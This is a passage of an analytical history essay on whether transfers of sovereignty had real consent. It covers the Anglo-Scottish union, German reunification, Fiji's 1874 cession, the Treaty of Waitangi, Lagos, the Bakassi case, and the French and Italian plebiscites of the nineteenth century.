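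Eastern Germans mostly approve of the result. Knauth (2026) reports in *Umfrage* on a YouGov and Sinus survey from that summer in which 67 percent of people in eastern Germany called the fall of the Wall and unification good fortune for the country, slightly more than in the West. In the same survey, 57 percent of easterners said Germans had not grown together into one nation. The public broadcaster ARD has also reported that eastern Germans see more advantages than disadvantages in unification.

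These figures support only limited conclusions. The eastern sample in the YouGov survey included all of Berlin, and many respondents were children in 1990 or not yet born. People can also be glad of a decision they never agreed to, as a patient may be glad of an operation that nobody asked her about. The figures don't show that the lack of a referendum caused the sense of distance. Lost jobs and lower wages are at least as likely to have caused it, and 45 percent of westerners feel the same distance.

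### The two votes compared

| Test | Scotland, 1707 | East Germany, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled body | Weak: few voters, and no election on union | Strong on unity, weaker on the route |
| Freedom from force | Partial: threats to trade, and troops near the border | Strong |
| Real alternatives | Weak: England refused a federal union | Partial: Article 146 was available, but the majority ruled it out |
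| Adequate information | Fairly good: months of public debate on printed articles | Mixed: a familiar constitution, but false hopes about the economy |
| Honest procedure | Mixed: recorded votes, but secret payments | Strong |
| Power to refuse | Real in law, costly in practice | Real in law, costly in practice |
| A way back | None in the treaty | None in the treaty |

Scots were surprisingly well informed about the terms of union. Their parliament spent more than three months on the articles while pamphleteers argued over them. East Germans knew the Basic Law better than they knew how unification would affect their jobs. On July 1, 1990, the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, promised them that nobody would be worse off and many would be better off. Within a few years, about a third of the jobs in the East had gone.

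England was only part of the reason that members lacked alternatives. According to the *Times Higher Education* review *Regrets?*, opponents of the union who did not want the Stuarts back never developed a republican or Scottish royal alternative to the Hanoverian succession. Members who disliked both the union and the Stuarts therefore had no other option to vote for.

Both parliaments could have voted no, and the Volkskammer did reject immediate accession, but both were under pressure. England could have revived its trade sanctions against Scotland, and by August 1990 East Germany used West Germany's currency and depended on its aid. England had created much of the danger that its treaty removed, whereas East Germany's economy was failing mainly because of how its own rulers had run it, although the sudden switch to the West German mark made the collapse worse.

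Neither the Scots nor the East Germans had a way to leave their union, so much depended on how much say they had afterwards. The Volkskammer sent 144 members to a Bundestag of 663, which matched the East's share of the population. Scotland had about a sixth of Britain's people but got only 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, one more than the English county of Cornwall. Scotland's guarantees under the union soon came under strain, because both parliaments that had agreed to them no longer existed. In 1712 the new British Parliament restored landowners' right to choose parish ministers, which the Church of Scotland considered a breach of the union.

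The next year the government proposed a malt tax that many Scots thought the treaty forbade. In the House of Lords, the Earl of Findlater, who as Scotland's chancellor had helped pass the union, proposed dissolving it. The peers present split evenly, and the motion failed by four proxy votes. Winning would only have allowed him to introduce a bill, which would have needed the approval of a parliament with a large English majority.

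## Consent given by rulers: Fiji in 1874 and colonial treaties of cession

The Scottish and East German parliaments had settled rules about who could sit and vote in them, but when a ruler cedes a country, people may not agree that he rules it. European empires acquired much of Africa and the Pacific through treaties with kings and chiefs, and often decided which chiefs to recognize. Fiji is one of the more favorable cases, because its leading chief asked Britain to take over and Britain refused more than once before it accepted.

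### A debt and an offer

Cakobau, spelled Thakombau in older sources, was chief of Bau, a small island off Viti Levu, Fiji's largest island. He had more influence than any other chief, and foreigners found it convenient to treat him as king of all Fiji. An American agent claimed $5,000 in compensation after Fijians looted his burning house, and American claims later passed $45,000. The Americans held Cakobau responsible and frightened him into acknowledging the debt, according to History Today's *The British Acquisition of Fiji*.

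In 1858 the captain of an American warship gave Cakobau a year to pay and threatened force if he did not, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Cession of the Feejean Archipelago to Great Britain*. On October 8 Cakobau promised to pay. *The Colonial Office and the Annexation of Fiji* (1950) recounts that four days later he signed a deed, drafted by the newly arrived British consul, that ceded all of Fiji to Britain.

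London sent Colonel Smythe to investigate. He reported that Cakobau had no claim to be king of Fiji, and that the other chiefs would submit to him only under "foreign compulsion". Britain declined the offer in 1862. Smythe also thought the islands useless for shipping and unpromising for cotton, so it is hard to tell how much Cakobau's lack of authority mattered.

The debt was still unpaid in 1868, when Cakobau promised 200,000 acres that were not his to give to an Australian company that agreed to pay the Americans. Two British investigators, Commodore James Goodenough and Consul Edgar Layard, later called the American claim "unfairly made and unfairly pressed". Their report is enclosed with *General Schenck to Mr. Fish*, a dispatch from the American minister in London to his government.

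### The settlers' kingdom

A cotton boom during the American Civil War brought in settlers, mostly British subjects from Australia and New Zealand. By 1871 the merchants of Levuka, the main settlement, wanted courts where they could recover debts from the planters, and a government that could attract a new steamship line. A few of them arranged to have Cakobau recognized as King of Fiji. They called the foreign residents together and read out a speech in his name announcing a ministry of two chiefs and several settlers. Goodenough and Layard wrote that neither Cakobau nor any other Fijian understood what was happening. They estimated that he then directly ruled less than a third of the island group.

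Settlers elected a parliament, which passed a law in 1872 that made Fijians do hard labor on a settler's plantation if they did not pay the poll tax. In two years the government spent £124,000 and ran up £87,000 of debt, almost all of it for the settlers' purposes. The chiefs had accepted responsibility for this debt, but the two investigators thought the chiefs did not understand what they owed.

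British subjects had caused many of Fiji's troubles, although the British government had not caused them and had discouraged settlement there. The crisis therefore differed from Capua's, in which Rome had played no part before the city asked for help. Like Fiji, Newfoundland gave up self-rule in a debt crisis, but its own elected ministers had borrowed the money.

### From seventeen conditions to none

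Goodenough and Layard were instructed to treat annexation as a last resort, but they firmly supported it. When asked whether the chiefs had authority to cede the islands, they answered that the chiefs had full power to do so, and gave no reasons. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that no chief could dispose of the land of lesser chiefs and people without those people's consent. These statements are compatible, since a government can cede territory without owning the farms in it. But a chief who could not sell other people's land needed some other source of authority to change who governed them, and Goodenough and Layard did not identify one in the report.

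The investigators also reported that ordinary Fijians wanted annexation more than the high chiefs did. This is plausible, because the chiefs took food, mats and oil from their people more or less at will. But they added that people were generally unwilling to disagree with a superior chief, which makes the evidence of popular support hard to assess.

In March 1874 Cakobau and other chiefs offered to cede Fiji on 17 conditions, which Cakobau's British chief minister, John Thurston, had drawn up. One would have given chiefs seats on the governing council, and another would have made Britain take over the debts without an inquiry. Lord Carnarvon, the colonial secretary, told the House of Lords that the conditions were impracticable and that only an unconditional cession would do. According to the *Times* report that Schenck enclosed, Viscount Canterbury replied that ministers were ready to refuse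 the chiefs' offer and accept one that nobody had made. Lord Kimberley, Carnarvon's predecessor, thought Fijians needed to know clearly what their future rights would be.

Carnarvon sent Sir Hercules Robinson, the governor of New South Wales, to explain this to the chiefs. Papers Past's *The Cession of Fiji* contains a newspaper account of his talk with Cakobau aboard a British warship. Robinson said it was "merely a question of yes or no", and offered to explain what Britain would do if the answer was no. Cakobau agreed that setting conditions was not chief-like. He said that if he gave another chief a canoe, he would not stipulate which days to sail it or what rope to use. He would give it outright and trust the man to make the return he knew Cakobau expected.

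Cakobau's example may show that he misunderstood the proposal, though the newspaper thought it showed how well he had grasped it. In the example, the gift creates an obligation that both chiefs recognize, whereas Britain wanted an unconditional cession to avoid such obligations. Cakobau also had a more practical reason to agree. He said that if Fiji did not cede, it would be like driftwood for the first passer-by to pick up, and the white settlers would swallow it.

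Cakobau and 12 other chiefs completed the cession at Levuka on October 10, 1874. They included Ma'afu, a Tongan who ruled the eastern islands and was Cakobau's chief rival. PacLII's *The Deed of Cession of Fiji to Great Britain* transfers full sovereignty over the islands and their inhabitants and lets the Queen decide how to govern them. It also gives the Crown all land that foreigners had not genuinely bought and that no chief or tribe was using or would probably need. In return, Robinson promised to respect the chiefs' rights as far as British rule allowed, and to deal fairly with debts, land claims and pensions. The chiefs had earlier tried to set conditions on these subjects.

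The procedure was careful about translation. The chiefs chose the interpreter, who wrote out a Fijian version, read it to them and attached a copy. They knew they were giving up sovereignty but probably did not know what would follow, since Goodenough and Layard had written that the chiefs could not foresee how colonial government would affect their customs.

### Whom the chiefs spoke for

The 13 chiefs signed "for themselves and their respective tribes" and ceded the whole of Fiji. They included Cakobau, two of his sons and two of his longtime allies, according to The Fiji Times' *Signing of the Deed of Cession*. Ritova and Katonivere signed although they were rivals for the same title. Almost all of the signatories ruled coastal or island peoples.

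The peoples of the Viti Levu highlands had no comparable representation. Estimates of their number ran from 7,000 to 20,000, or 5 to 14 percent of Fijians. *Epidemics in Fiji's history* (Halter, Nicole and Subramani, 2023) notes that Cakobau had never conquered them. They resented others surrendering their land without their consent. British officials could hardly have believed that the highlanders consented, since months before the cession Goodenough and Layard had advised that a colonial government might need to subdue the highlands in its first years, and that 400 men could do it in a single campaign.

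Officials did not explain the new government to the highlanders until January 1875, when Layard and other officials, some of whom had measles, met nearly 70 highland chiefs at Navuso. The chiefs went home after Layard assured them that British rule would not unduly disrupt their lives.

Cakobau had caught measles on a visit to Sydney that Robinson had arranged, and nobody quarantined his ship when it returned. The official estimate is that the disease killed 40,000 Fijians, about a quarter of the population, though Halter and colleagues think the toll was probably between 30,000 and 40,000. At least three of the 13 signatories were dead within months. Highlanders concluded that foreigners had spread the disease deliberately to take their land, and they drove out the mission teachers. Within a year an alliance of highland tribes was at war with the colony. Sir Arthur Gordon, the colony's first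 permanent governor, put down the rising in 1876, and the New Zealand newspaper Waka Maori reported that August that several of the rising's leaders had been hanged.

The war does not clearly show whether the highlanders had consented, because many would have had reason to fight after the epidemic even if they had welcomed the cession. Stronger evidence that they had not consented is that they resisted Cakobau's government in 1873, when it took about 1,000 men, women and children prisoner, and that nobody asked them about the cession before it happened. The chiefs had a much better claim to speak for the coastal peoples by the custom of the time, though that claim rested on rank and conquest and gave commoners no say.

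### What Fijians got

The deed would have let Britain take a great deal of land, but Gordon banned further sales and vested most of the unsold land in Fijian communities. In *The People Versus the Commission*, Nicole (2014) describes how ordinary Fijians resisted for decades attempts to register their land. Gordon's critics say he turned flexible customs into rigid laws and held back the islands' development. Even so, Fijians kept far more of their land than Māori did in New Zealand.

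Cakobau's trust in British generosity was therefore partly justified. But this protection depended on Governor Gordon's views, and the deed would have given Fijians little to enforce if he had held different ones. Fijians also could not control other consequences of his policies. Gordon restricted their employment and brought in indentured workers from India to replace them, and by 1946 people of Indian descent slightly outnumbered indigenous Fijians.

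Fiji became independent on October 10, 1970, exactly 96 years after the cession, although the deed of cession had no provision for Fiji to withdraw. *Indigeneity*, a study of Rotumans in Fiji, shows that the new constitution began by recalling the deed, which it described as a solemn agreement in which the chiefs "signified their loyalty" to the Queen.

### Two texts at Waitangi

Robinson at least made clear to Cakobau that he was giving up sovereignty. Britain's representative at Waitangi in New Zealand in February 1840, William Hobson, did not make this clear to the rangatira, or chiefs. The missionary Henry Williams and his son translated Hobson's English draft overnight, and the two texts differ on what the rangatira were giving up.

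| Article | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chiefs cede all the rights and powers of sovereignty | The chiefs give the Queen kāwanatanga, or governorship |
| 2 | They keep possession of their lands, forests and fisheries | They keep tino rangatiratanga, or full chieftainship, over lands, villages and treasured things |
| 3 | Māori gain the rights of British subjects | Māori gain the rights of British subjects |

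More than 500 chiefs eventually signed, and all but about 40 of them signed the Māori text. Williams built "kāwanatanga" from the English word "governor". Northern chiefs had used the stronger words "mana" and "kīngitanga" to declare their independence in 1835, but neither word appears in the first article.

The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, concluded in *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) that Hobson did not explain the treaty well enough to make up for its faulty translation. Hobson and his agents described a power to control British settlers and so protect Māori. The chiefs asked whether the governor would be above them or their equal, and signed after being assured that he would be their equal. The Tribunal found that they agreed to share authority with him but kept the power to make law for their own people.

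When the chiefs asked about the danger, they received a false assurance, so their questions are weak evidence that they understood it. The legal historian Ned Fletcher raises a stronger objection in *The English Text of the Treaty of Waitangi* (2022), where he argues that the British drafters meant a sovereignty compatible with Māori self-government. On his reading the texts can be reconciled, but they give the Crown much less than it later took.

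Where a treaty's texts differ, it seems fair to hold the side that wrote and explained them responsible, since it could most easily have prevented the confusion. The Tribunal reasoned this way, and American courts have long read treaties with Native American nations as those nations would have understood them. Without this rule, a stronger party could gain by explaining the terms badly.

The Crown maintains that the finding changes nothing. "There is no question that the Crown has sovereignty in New Zealand," the attorney-general, Chris Finlayson, told the NZ Herald. In 2017 the Crown declined to respond to the finding at the inquiry's closing hearings (Te Ao Māori News, *Crown rejects finding that Ngapuhi did not cede sovereignty*, 2017). The two positions don't strictly conflict, because the Tribunal considered only the northern chiefs who signed that February and left open how the Crown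 later acquired the sovereignty it now exercises. But if both are right, the Crown's authority over those chiefs' descendants rests on something other than the consent it claimed in 1840.

New Zealand's courts mostly enforce the Treaty of Waitangi only where a statute refers to it, so Parliament can reduce its legal effect. In July 2026 the Waitangi Tribunal recommended an immediate pause in the government's program to change these references (Tukaki 2026, *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms*). That September the ACT Party promised to wind up the Tribunal (Manza 2026, *New group 'Queen Victoria's pledge' launches in response to tiriti breaches*).

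### A signature under the guns at Lagos

In Lagos, now Nigeria's largest city, the king ceded his territory under threat of force. British ships had bombarded the town in 1851 and replaced its king with a rival who promised to end the slave trade. Ten years later the British government decided to annex it. In the summer of 1861 a naval commander and the acting consul invited the next king, Dosunmu, aboard HMS *Prometheus* and told him to cede his kingdom. When he resisted, they threatened to fire on the town. He signed the treaty on August 6 and soon complained to Queen Victoria that he had done so under threat.

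Dosunmu kept his title and received a pension. Nobody disputed that Lagos had a king, so the treaty does better than Fiji's deed on who was entitled to sign, although Britain had put Dosunmu's father on the throne by force, which complicates his claim. The treaty fails badly on freedom from force and the power to refuse.

### How courts treat these treaties now

International courts judge an old treaty by the law of its own time, a principle called intertemporal law, so the modern rule against coerced treaties does not apply to agreements made in the 19th century. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 2002 in *Cameroon v. Nigeria*, a dispute over the Bakassi peninsula.

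In 1884 the kings and chiefs of Old Calabar signed a treaty placing themselves under British protection and agreeing not to deal with other powers without Britain's approval. The treaty did not mention ceding land. In 1913 Britain agreed on a boundary with Germany that put Bakassi on the German side, in what became Cameroon. Nigeria later argued that Britain, as protector, had a duty to look after the territory but had never owned it, and so could not give it away. On this view, the kings and chiefs kept title until it passed to Nigeria at independence.

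The Court rejected the argument. It held that treaties of this kind were agreements with important local rulers, not with states, and that colonial powers of the period had treated them as a basis for governing. It noted that it had seen no evidence that the chiefs protested in 1913. It acknowledged that this way of acquiring territory does not reflect current law, but held that its legal effects still stand. The judges awarded Bakassi to Cameroon by 13 votes to 3.

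This approach avoids reopening the colonial agreements on which many of the world's borders depend, which could start wars. But under the Court's reasoning, the chiefs could give Britain authority and yet could not hold it to the terms. An absence of protest is also weak evidence of agreement from people who had little chance of being heard. The Court's decision establishes who owns Bakassi, but it is not a finding that anyone there had consented. Nigeria completed the handover in 2008 without a referendum among the inhabitants, many of whom considered themselves Nigerian.

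Courts have been more willing to protect land than self-government. In 1921 the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for Britain's colonies, held in *Amodu Tijani* that Dosunmu's cession of Lagos had not extinguished its communities' rights to their land. The colonial government therefore had to compensate them for land it took, but not for their loss of self-government.

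## Votes that confirmed power already taken: France from 1800 to 1870 and Italy from 1860 to 1870

Unlike the chiefs who ceded Fiji and the king who ceded Lagos, the Bonapartes in France and the founders of the Kingdom of Italy held votes. They let nearly every adult man take part at a time when most European states reserved voting for the well-off. But they usually held the vote after taking power. Such a vote is a ratification after the fact, which approves a change of power that has already happened and that a No would not reverse.

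Whether a vote only ratified power already taken depends on what would have happened if No had won. Nobody can know this for certain, but there is usually good evidence. Organizers who used their new powers before the count was finished, or who announced that the new order was permanent before anyone had voted, would very likely have kept power whatever the result.

Innes writes in *Popular consent and the european order* that Napoleon "further instrumentalized, then abandoned" the votes that revolutionary France had used to justify new regimes and annexations. The French votes described here concerned self-government and changed no borders, since each was on whether to accept or keep a ruler whom the French would find hard to remove. The Italian votes transferred whole states from one sovereign to another.

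### Seven votes for two Bonapartes

| Year | What voters had to approve | Announced result, Yes to No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | A constitution with Napoleon Bonaparte as First Consul | 3,011,007 to 1,562 | 46% announced, about 24% in fact |
| 1802 | Napoleon as consul for life | 3,653,600 to 8,374 | About half |
| 1804 | A hereditary empire in his family | 3,572,329 to 2,579 | No more than about half |
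| 1815 | A revised imperial constitution, after his return from exile | 1,305,206 to 4,206 | About a fifth |
| 1851 | Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte staying in power and writing a constitution | 7,481,231 to 647,292 | 82% |
| 1852 | A restored empire under Louis-Napoleon | 7,824,189 to 253,145 | 80% |
| 1870 | Liberal reforms to that empire | 7,350,142 to 1,538,825 | 81% |

Napoleon took power in November 1799, when soldiers cleared the lower house of the French parliament. His new constitution was in force by the end of December, but voting on it continued into February. The historian Malcolm Crook writes in *The Resistible Rise of Napoleon Bonaparte* that most people had been presented with a fait accompli and preferred to wait and see.

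Napoleon's brother Lucien, the interior minister, announced just over 3 million Yes votes. Historians largely accepted that figure until 1972, when Claude Langlois published archival research showing that only about 1.55 million people had voted Yes. Lucien's ministry had padded the local returns, in some places by thousands of votes.

Lucien falsified the turnout. He did not need to change the outcome, since nearly everyone who voted was in favor, but three quarters of the electorate had not voted. His fraud suggests that he thought this would look bad. Crook concludes that most Frenchmen were still reserving judgment on the regime, though he notes that a winter vote during an economic crisis was likely to have a low turnout anyway.

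Very few people voted No under Napoleon because the ballot was not secret. Voters signed their names in registers that lay open for days in town halls, courts and notaries' offices, so anyone who voted No gave the authorities a signed record of it. Napoleon's police were already watching both royalists and radicals.

By 1802 Napoleon had made peace with Britain and settled the dispute with the Catholic Church that began during the Revolution. Crook finds much more solid support in that year's vote, but adds that voters "had little alternative" to recognizing what he calls another coup. The Senate had already been preparing to extend Napoleon's rule.

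On May 18, 1804, the Senate declared Napoleon emperor and made the title hereditary. According to History Today's *Napoleon is Crowned Emperor of the French*, the public voted only on the clause making the title hereditary. Taken literally, this meant that a majority for No would have left Napoleon emperor but without a hereditary title. He made his brothers Joseph and Louis princes before the result came in, according to the history site Napoleon-Empire.

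### Refusing by staying home

Since voting No was risky, abstention is a better measure of how many people withheld their support. The clearest example is the vote of 1815. Napoleon had escaped from Elba, driven out King Louis XVIII and promised a more liberal constitution. He was back in Paris and his officials ran the vote, but about four fifths of the electorate did not vote, and there were over 2 million fewer Yes votes than in 1804.

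France's loss of Belgium, the Rhineland and its Italian departments explains part of this fall. People also had reason to fear signing Napoleon's list when the allied armies might soon bring back the king, as they did that summer. But the low turnout shows that Napoleon's government could not, or would not, force people to sign. Many of the 3.6 million who signed in 1802 could probably have stayed home too, so their votes are some evidence of support.

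The regional pattern also suggests that officials did not simply invent the returns everywhere. A map in CHNM's *Abstention Rate in Napoleonic Plebiscites*, from an American center for digital history, marks the areas where more than 80 percent abstained. Support was weakest in the west, where royalists had fought the Revolution, and strongest in the east and center. Officials who were inventing numbers would have had little reason to reproduce the country's political geography.

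But the votes of 1800 and 1815, held soon after Napoleon took or retook power, had by far the lowest turnouts. Turnout therefore probably depended on whether people expected him to last, as well as on what they thought of him. People who signed because the regime looked permanent were adjusting to it rather than choosing it.

*Napoleon and the Foundation of the Empire* (2010) makes a stronger case for popular support. It argues that Napoleon could not have turned a republic into an empire without wide backing from both ordinary people and the elite, and that many of them felt a personal bond with him. Its evidence includes letters and petitions from across France. Some are hard to interpret, since at least one officer recalled feeling obliged to sign, but letters that private citizens wrote unprompted are better evidence of support than names in a register.

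### The vote after the coup of 1851

Napoleon's nephew Louis-Napoleon first came to power honestly, winning a contested presidential election in December 1848 with about three quarters of the vote. The constitution barred him from running for a second consecutive term, and the National Assembly failed to change it. On December 2, 1851, his troops occupied Paris, he dissolved the Assembly, and his police arrested leading members. Uprisings followed in parts of the provinces. The government imposed martial law on about a third of the country, arrested thousands of opponents, and held a vote on December 20 and 21.

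Voters had to say whether they wanted to keep Louis-Napoleon in authority and delegate to him the power to write a constitution. When they approved this, the constitution did not yet exist, and he had published only five principles for it, including a ten-year term for the head of state and ministers who would answer to the head of state alone.

Louis-Napoleon at first brought back his uncle's open registers. The prefect of police and others warned him that such clumsy pressure would look terrible, and after two days he switched to a secret ballot. By then the armed forces had begun voting in the registers. Although their votes were not secret, about 11 percent of soldiers and 24 percent of sailors voted No, compared with 8 percent nationally. Louis-Napoleon had the registers burned, saying that he did not want to know his opponents' names.

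The supposedly secret ballot also gave voters little privacy, since France had no voting booths until 1913. Officials handed out printed Yes ballots, but No ballots were scarce, so opponents usually had to write their own, which was hard for those who could not write. Most opposition newspapers had disappeared. Some polling stations counted irregular Yes ballots but threw out irregular No ballots. The government worried more about abstention than about No votes, so officials read out the voters' names and then called again for those who had not come. This made staying home a more conspicuous way to refuse in 1851 than it had been in 1815.

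Some people refused to vote Yes anyway. *Subversive voting, or how the French spoil their ballot papers* (Oxford University Press, 2015) reproduces a picture celebrating the Second Republic of 1848 that somebody in Dijon had cast as a No vote. Others wrote insults on their ballots, defaced the ones they had been given, or cast blank paper.

Dijon voted Yes by 4,105 to 2,313 in 1851. In November 1852, when the question was whether to restore the empire, it voted Yes by 4,908 to 479. The No vote also fell from 6,000 to 1,241 in Toulouse and from 2,257 to 249 in Limoges. Economic recovery and a year of order may have won over some opponents. But the government had also spent that year deporting and imprisoning opponents, and the electoral rolls had shrunk, by 24 percent in Paris. Some of the missing voters were dead or had criminal convictions, and officials had drawn up the 1851 rolls in a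 hurry, so the smaller rolls don't prove a purge.

### Would Louis-Napoleon have won a free vote?

The novelist Victor Hugo, who fled the country after the coup, wrote that Louis-Napoleon had put his hand into every man's conscience and stolen his vote. George Sand, also a republican, disagreed. In May 1852 she wrote to the Italian nationalist Giuseppe Mazzini that there had been excessive terror and slander, but that the people would have voted the same way without them. She thought they were proud of having chosen Louis-Napoleon as president in 1848.

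Sand's view is more convincing, partly because she reached a conclusion she disliked. Louis-Napoleon had already won an election against real opponents. The Assembly he dissolved was unpopular with many workers because in 1850 it had taken the vote away from about 30 percent of the electorate. He restored these voting rights on the day of the coup. Falsification of the count also seems to have been rare in 1851, unlike in 1800.

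The margin is much less believable. The district of Béziers, in the south, rose against the coup in December 1851. A few weeks later, the official count there put Yes ahead of No by 56 percent of all registered voters, a better result for Louis-Napoleon than in the surrounding department. Fear is a likelier explanation than a change of mind, though some rebels may have changed theirs. In the royalist Vendée, which had not been repressed as Béziers had, 82 percent of voters in the canton of Palluau abstained.

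Louis-Napoleon would probably have won a free vote, though by a smaller margin. It is unclear whether a No vote would have removed him. He controlled the army, had locked up the leaders who might have replaced him, and had dissolved the only body that could have taken over. A crushing defeat might have split the army and brought him down, but he had given voters no lawful way to make him leave.

In 1870 Louis-Napoleon, by then Emperor Napoleon III, asked the French to approve the liberal reforms made since 1860. A republican who liked the reforms could vote Yes and strengthen the emperor, or vote No and seem to oppose the reforms. About 83 percent of voters voted Yes, although a majority in Paris voted No. Four months later the Prussians captured the emperor at Sedan, a crowd in Paris proclaimed a republic, and almost nobody defended the empire. Defeat in war would have damaged any government,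 but the seven million Yes votes gave the empire very little protection.

### Italy's votes and the armies on the ground

In 1859 Italy was still divided into separate states. The Kingdom of Sardinia, usually called Piedmont after its main territory, took over most of the others within two years. Its prime minister, Count Cavour, had the support of Napoleon III, who received Savoy and Nice in return. Piedmont gained Lombardy from Austria by treaty in 1859 without a popular vote, but all the territories in the table below voted on their transfer.

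| Territory and date | Official result, Yes to No | Forces in control |
|---|---|---|
| Tuscany, March 1860 | 366,571 to 14,925 | Forces of a provisional government allied with Piedmont |
| Emilia, including Romagna, March 1860 | 426,006 to 756 | Forces of a provisional government allied with Piedmont |
| Nice, April 1860 | 25,743 to 160 | French troops arriving as Piedmont withdrew |
| Savoy, April 1860 | 130,533 to 235 | Piedmont withdrawing, with French troops passing through |
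| Naples and the mainland South, October 1860 | 1,302,064 to 10,312 | Garibaldi's volunteers and the National Guard, except in the north |
| Sicily, October 1860 | 432,053 to 667 | Garibaldi's forces |
| Umbria, November 1860 | 97,040 to 380 | The Piedmontese army |
| The Marches, November 1860 | 133,807 to 1,212 | The Piedmontese army |
| Venetia, October 1866 | About 640,000 to 69 | The Italian army |
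| Rome and its province, October 1870 | 133,681 to 1,507 | The Italian army |

In every case, the forces in control belonged to a side that wanted a Yes, so nobody could vote under the protection of a neutral power. This doesn't show that soldiers changed the result.

The March 1860 vote was the most open. According to Osborne's *Italian provinces of Romagna, Emilia, and Tuscany vote for annexation*, voters could choose between joining Piedmont and forming a separate kingdom. The separate kingdom was a serious option because Napoleon III would have preferred to keep Tuscany separate. A strong vote for it would have made it difficult for Cavour to go ahead with annexation. In the table, the No column for Tuscany and Emilia counts votes for the separate kingdom, which about 4 percent of Tuscan voters chose.

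On paper, the votes in Nice and Savoy had a better claim than most to be real decisions. Piedmont ceded both regions in a treaty signed on March 24, before the vote, but the treaty said that the transfer would not constrain the will of the inhabitants, and neither parliament had yet approved it. Osborne's *In Italy, the inhabitants of Savoy vote in a plebiscite* notes that voters could answer only Yes or No. Many people in northern Savoy had wanted to join Switzerland, which was not on the ballot. France offered them a customs-free zone on the Swiss border instead, and thousands of them voted "Yes and zone", an unusual case of voters getting something for their consent. But both rulers had already agreed on the transfer in return for French support, and neither had made plans for a No.

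In Venetia, the French representative handed over the city of Venice on October 19, 1866, and Italian troops marched in the same day. Voting began two days later. In Rome, the vote came less than two weeks after the army arrived, according to *The 1870 Rome plebiscite* (2026) on the history blog Italy On This Day.

### The decree that came before the vote

The best evidence on what a No vote would have done comes from southern Italy. Giuseppe Garibaldi landed in Sicily in May 1860 with about a thousand volunteers and had taken Naples from its Bourbon king, Francis II, by September. Fruci's *Mitografia e storia dei plebisciti di unificazione nelle Due Sicilie*, a detailed defense of the southern votes, reports that Garibaldi decreed the kingdom an integral part of Italy on October 15, six days before the vote. Before the vote took place, the official newspaper explained that the decree did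 not change the situation, because everything indicated that an "immense majority" would vote for union.

Garibaldi was probably right about the majority, but the government announced the outcome six days early, so it was not waiting for permission. Fruci argues that plebiscites existed to approve changes after they had been made, and that it is anachronistic to expect them to offer a real choice between two outcomes.

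The ballot question left out most of what Italians were arguing about. Southerners voted yes or no on whether they wanted "Italy one and indivisible" with Victor Emmanuel and his descendants as constitutional kings. A Yes accepted Piedmont's king and, in practice, its constitution along with national unity. Voters who wanted a united republic, a federation, or union with guarantees for the South could not vote for it. Many democrats had wanted an elected assembly to negotiate terms, and Sicily's acting ruler had called one before abandoning the plan.

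### Three urns on a table

On the mainland, each polling station had an urn of printed Yes ballots, an urn of No ballots, and an empty urn in the middle. The voter took a ballot from one of the first two and dropped it into the middle one in front of officials and members of the National Guard, so everyone present could see which he had chosen.

Some supporters of unification wrote to the authorities before the vote to warn that the arrangement would keep timid voters away and give their enemies grounds for complaint. Francis II's foreign minister protested to the European powers within weeks, and Bourbon writers have repeated the charge ever since.

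Fruci replies that no European country had a properly secret ballot in 1860. British voters declared their choice aloud until 1872. Voters at the three urns were at least given No ballots, which Louis-Napoleon's officials had not reliably provided. This is good evidence that the Neapolitan authorities were not unusually dishonest. It is weaker evidence that people could refuse, since a custom can intimidate voters even if every country follows it. Public voting was also more dangerous during a revolution than in an ordinary British election, where opposing the winner did not mean opposing the existence of the state.

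Officials did allow some opposition. The interior minister ordered governors to respect all opinions, and he reprimanded a National Guard captain who had threatened to arrest a town councillor for not voting. A few men came to vote with a large No on their hats. No won in 24 communes, and in the village of Musellaro, in the Abruzzi, almost 83 percent voted No on a turnout of nearly 99 percent.

Most villages voted Yes almost unanimously, but a few voted No heavily, and some stayed away together. In Agerola, near Amalfi, only 26 of 943 registered voters took part. If individuals had been choosing freely, we would expect many villages to have split 80 to 20 or 60 to 40. Fruci explains that both sides thought a community ought to speak with one voice. A villager was often following his neighbors, or the people his neighbors depended on.

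### Landlords and priests

Most peasants in Tuscany were sharecroppers, who farmed a landlord's land in return for part of the crop. Many landlords favored union and led their tenants to the polls in procession, with flags and music. Some tenants may have shared their landlord's views, but a tenant who disagreed had reason to fear losing his farm if he took a different ballot in front of his landlord.

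Much of the Church opposed union. The Pope had lost Romagna, Umbria and the Marches to the new kingdom, and he regarded the votes as cover for theft. In the mainland South, many bishops and priests stayed away from the polls, and some threatened voters with excommunication. At Pontelandolfo, near Benevento, all the clergy boycotted the vote, as did the National Guard's captain and three of its officers. But in Sicily the clergy mostly supported union, partly because Sicilians disliked rule from Naples.

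The Pope's supporters boycotted the Rome vote of 1870 as well, which makes the result look more unanimous than the city was, though about four fifths of registered voters in Rome and its province took part. The Italian government had meant to leave the district around the Vatican to the Pope and had not arranged a vote there, but residents set up their own urn and voted for Italy. Because nobody had asked them to, theirs is one of the more convincing votes in the series.

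### Revolt in the South

In 243 of the mainland South's roughly 1,800 communes, either nobody voted or the returns came too late to count. Bourbon troops still held many of these places, and in others royalists stopped the voting. Fruci counts 86 deaths in nine of the worst episodes between October 21 and 24. At San Giovanni Rotondo, former Bourbon soldiers and local people smashed the ballot urns, replaced the portraits of Victor Emmanuel and Garibaldi with those of the Bourbon royal couple, and killed 22 prisoners as the National Guard approached. The authorities later shot ten of the rebels.

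Fruci argues that voting was often violent in this period and compares the southern deaths with those around France's election of April 1848, where a sample of 104 incidents left 49 people dead. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because nine episodes in southern Italy killed more people than the 104 French incidents. The French were also fighting over who would win an election, whereas many southerners were fighting over whether to hold a vote at all.

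The violence grew after the vote. For several years bands of peasants, former soldiers and outlaws fought the new state across the mainland South, and the government sent tens of thousands of troops against them. In August 1861 rebels near Pontelandolfo killed about 40 Italian soldiers, and the army burned the town in reprisal. A week-long revolt broke out in Palermo in 1866, even though Sicily had voted peacefully and almost unanimously for union.

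Conscription, new taxes and disputes over land turned many people against the new state after 1860, and some of the rebels were ordinary bandits, so these revolts were not simply the No vote that officials had suppressed. A person could sincerely vote for the new government in October and hate it by the following summer. But the revolts do show that a 99 percent Yes did not predict how people would behave when that government made demands on them.

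### The case for the Italian votes

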